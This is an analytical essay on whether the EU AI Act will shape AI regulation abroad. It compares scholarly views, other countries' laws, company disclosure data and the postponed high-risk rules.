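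In a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Anda Bologa cites Almada and Radu for a different point, that the EU moved ahead of multilateral talks such as the G7's Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe treaty. Bologa uses this to help explain why the Act has inspired so few other countries. Almada and Radu's article does mention a report that the Commission tried to delay the treaty talks, but they used it to illustrate the EU's ambition to shape AI rules abroad, and they expected the Act to spread.

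### Regulators that learn from one another

Ben Crum of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam summarises the article fairly in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, though he too gives it only a few sentences. He explains that Almada and Radu worry about what would spread with the Act if it became a global standard. He writes that they "do not exclude" this outcome, which slightly understates their confidence, since they called it likely.

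Crum doubts that the Act will set a global standard. He proposes instead Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance", in which jurisdictions share broad goals, such as safety and innovation, but do not know which rules will achieve them. Each writes its own rules, watches how the others' rules work and copies what looks useful. Their laws may converge over time, but none sets the rules for the rest. Crum treats this theory and the Brussels effect as two points on a spectrum.

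Crum's argument rests partly on the uncertainty of AI. The EU's earlier digital rules dealt with problems such as privacy and defamation, which had clear precedents before the internet. AI adds harms that nobody can yet estimate, from lost jobs to a loss of human control. Crum infers that each government has to weigh innovation against risk for itself. Companies may even want regulation, because customers will not trust AI without it.

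AI applications don't depend on a shared network, so customers can swap one model for another and developers can adapt their products to each market. Social media platforms are hard to split by country because their users and business customers all rely on the same network. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the Brussels effect as less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media.

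This only partly contradicts Almada and Radu, because they also expected companies to vary made-to-order systems by country. They based their case for non-divisibility on the large models underlying these systems. Crum says little about the cost of training such a model twice, although he cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a sign that scale may matter less than it did.

Crum's other argument concerns the content of the Act. He finds that, apart from the bans, a registration system and some disclosure duties, it mostly prescribes procedures. A provider must manage risks and document its choices, but the Act seldom specifies which choices are right. National authorities supervise high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models using a code of practice that companies, academics and civil society groups help to write. Crum thinks other countries will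 find such an open-ended law hard to copy, and that the EU will adjust it as it learns.

Almada and Radu noticed the same vagueness but concluded, more pessimistically, that providers and standards bodies would fill the gaps with their own reading of people's rights. Under Crum's theory, regulators could find a weakness and correct it before other jurisdictions copied it, but they are most likely to miss the harms that providers do not measure. Jurisdictions that copy the Act selectively could also leave out the other European laws that fill some of its gaps.

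### Pagallo's doubts and Bradford's hopes

Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin is more sceptical than Crum and argues that the Act will not trigger a Brussels effect. Crum reports two of his reasons, that the Act is ambiguous in many places and that the technology may soon outpace it. Bologa adds a third, which Pagallo calls the "patchwork effect": the Act combines product safety checks, fundamental rights tests and voluntary codes in one law, which would make it hard for foreign legislators to copy.

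Pagallo sees much the same mixture that Almada and Radu blame for weak protection as a reason the Act will not spread beyond Europe. His argument is stronger against the idea that other governments will copy the Act than against the de facto effect. A company that sells AI in Europe has to comply with the Act however confusing it is, and may then prefer not to build a second version for other markets.

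Bradford was much more hopeful. In *Digital Empires* (2023), she wrote that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". She also expected the EU's rights-driven model of digital regulation to prevail among democracies over the market-driven American one. Crum points out that she wrote before the EU adopted the final Act and never mentioned ChatGPT in the book.

The description "rights-driven" suits the GDPR well, but Almada and Radu argue that the AI Act is a different kind of law, so a country could adopt its rules without adopting the model that Bradford admires. Bradford does not appear to have answered them. Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, cites a 2024 work of hers, but that work concerns a separate dispute over whether EU regulation stifles innovation.

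### Almada's change of emphasis

Almada returned to the Act's global influence twice in early 2025, in that handbook chapter (drafted in January) and in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (published in March). In both he expects the Act to have influence, but less than the GDPR. He and Radu had also predicted only a limited Brussels effect in their 2024 article, but that article was mainly about what would happen if the Act spread, while the later pieces are mainly about what might stop it.

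In the March piece, Almada divides the obstacles into friction and resistance. Friction comes from existing conditions, such as a shortage of the experts a country needs to apply rules on high-risk systems. Resistance is deliberate. Companies may lobby against EU-style rules, and governments may prefer to develop their own law or follow another ally.

In 2024, Almada and Radu conceded that the Act's weak protection of rights could make it less strict than some foreign laws, but argued that it would probably spread anyway. In March 2025, however, Almada listed this weakness as a source of friction.

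In the 2024 article, a shortage of experts was mainly a reason for governments to copy the Act. In the January chapter, Almada suggests it may also be an obstacle. He writes that a country might copy the Act to benefit from the EU's regulatory work, or might pass a similar text and then lack the means to enforce it.

The new emphasis makes the forecast more plausible. It also makes the warning less urgent, because a law with less influence abroad can do less harm there. But Almada has not withdrawn the warning, and the chapter still cites the argument that the Act's spread might undermine the EU's aims. The March piece adds a related worry about "regulatory monocultures", in which laws that differ in detail rely on the same concepts, so a single social or technological change could make them all ineffective.

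### What other countries copied

South Korea is the best test of the argument so far because its law is already in force. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and enforcement began in 2026, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026). Like the EU, South Korea has a category for riskier systems, which it calls "high-impact", and requires some transparency.

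According to Bologa, South Korea's law drops the EU's outright bans and its requirement for a long technical file before sale. Developers of high-impact systems file a risk review with the science ministry and may seek outside certification. The authorities mostly act once a system is on the market, and fines cannot exceed 30 million won (about €21,000), whereas the EU's can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. Bologa also contrasts South Korea's lack of mandatory outside audits with the EU's approach, but the difference is smaller than this suggests, since the EU lets the provider of a hiring tool assess itself.

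South Korea therefore adopted the idea of risk categories but left out much of the product safety procedure. If its law protects rights poorly, faithful copying of the EU is not the obvious cause. Almada argues that the EU's influence is subtler, in that South Korea and Brazil both divide AI applications into risk tiers and regulate them with established tools of risk regulation, so their approach resembles the EU's even where their texts differ.

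That kind of influence could extend the side effect abroad even if other countries don't copy the Act's articles, but it is hard to prove. Other bodies spread the same ideas, and the EU has borrowed some of them itself. Almada notes that it took its definition of an AI system from the OECD.

Brazil's bill fits the argument less well. It dates from 2023 and, much like the EU's Act, sorts systems into excessive, high and lower risk. Yet Almada finds that it puts more emphasis on individual rights. Its drafters borrowed the framework and strengthened the part that he and Radu consider weak. Bologa reports that industry pressure has since weakened some of the high-risk provisions, but that pressure came from lobbying in Brazil. The Senate approved the bill in late 2024 and sent it to the lower house. For Brazil, the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's 2026 list of existing AI rules includes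 only the data protection law.

Peru comes closer to simply copying the EU. Bologa counts two Peruvian AI laws that echo the EU's approach and seventeen further bills, but adds that analysts doubt the country has the oversight to enforce them. Poor enforcement would leave people with less protection than the laws promise. Almada and Radu describe a different problem, in which the rules fail to address harms to rights even when authorities apply them as written.

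Some governments have dealt with rights more directly. Almada reports that American lawyers describe Colorado's 2024 AI law as influenced by the EU, but the law as signed required safeguards against discrimination in areas such as employment and housing. Switzerland rejected the Act's approach and chose to implement the Council of Europe's Framework Convention by adjusting its existing laws. Norway is adopting the Act, but as a member of the European Economic Area it takes over most single-market law anyway, so its choice reveals little about the Brussels effect. There is no evidence in any of these cases that a government gave up a stronger law to copy the Act.

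### What companies disclose

The best data on companies come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, who studied 2,972 mostly large firms around the world. They found that 13% of the firms say they align their AI strategy with a formal governance framework, and 53% of those cite the AI Act. In a Euronews article on the same data, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, Hajdari reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU.

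These percentages describe a small group. About 386 companies have a framework, and about 205 of them cite the Act. Of those 205, about 96 are based outside the EU, roughly 3% of the whole sample.

The pattern fits Bradford's theory. Information technology firms make up nearly 40% of the non-EU companies that cite the Act, and American companies 35%. Hajdari quotes the Foundation's conclusion that the effect is "not yet broad-based" but concentrated where companies have the strongest market reasons to follow the EU.

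Hajdari also writes that nearly half the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. That does not follow from where they have their headquarters, because the Act also applies to foreign companies, as the same article explains. An American company that cites the Act may only be describing its duties in Europe, which would not be a de facto Brussels effect.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO used a language model to extract information from public documents, checked at least 10% of the sample by hand and invited companies to correct the results. This method measures what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do, so citing the Act does not show that a company complies with it.

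The report found that 72% of the companies disclose no impact assessment of their AI, and that only 7% of the rest report assessing its impact on human rights. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights, according to Hajdari. One would expect such figures if companies concentrated on technical requirements and neglected rights, as Almada and Radu feared.

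Most companies in the sample do not cite the Act, so the Act cannot explain why rights checks are rare in general. Better evidence would come from comparing companies that follow the Act with similar companies that do not, or the same companies before and after they adopted its rules.

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, takes the data as a sign that the Brussels effect is not dead. It nevertheless proposes a harder test of the Act's success: whether people can learn when AI affects them, challenge harmful results and hold someone to account. It also notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services, which shows that companies can sometimes divide products that look indivisible.

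### The postponed high-risk rules

The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which Almada and Radu expected to shape AI worldwide, do not yet apply even in the EU. The original Act set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

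The postponement delays the main test of the prediction but does not refute it, since the prediction had no deadline. Until a company has to make its hiring tool comply in Europe, it has little reason to sell a compliant version elsewhere. The delay is longest for AI in regulated products, where forecasters in 2022 were most confident that companies would follow EU rules worldwide.

Evidence could come sooner from general-purpose models, because the Act's rules for them already apply. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with elements of the EU's code of practice for these models to keep their access to the European market. If a developer sells much the same model everywhere, users outside Europe may benefit from the testing it does for the EU. The companies' alignment is the most promising sign of a de facto effect so far, but it shows only what they have undertaken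 to do, not that they now give rights less attention.

Delay may also reduce the EU's influence. South Korea's rules took effect before the EU's high-risk rules, so a government that wants to see such a law in operation can already study South Korea's. Crum reported in 2025 that pressure from the United States, and similar signals from European companies and politicians, had led the Commission to consider pausing the Act's implementation. Almada had expected such resistance to limit the Act's spread abroad, and by then it was affecting the Act's timetable within the EU.
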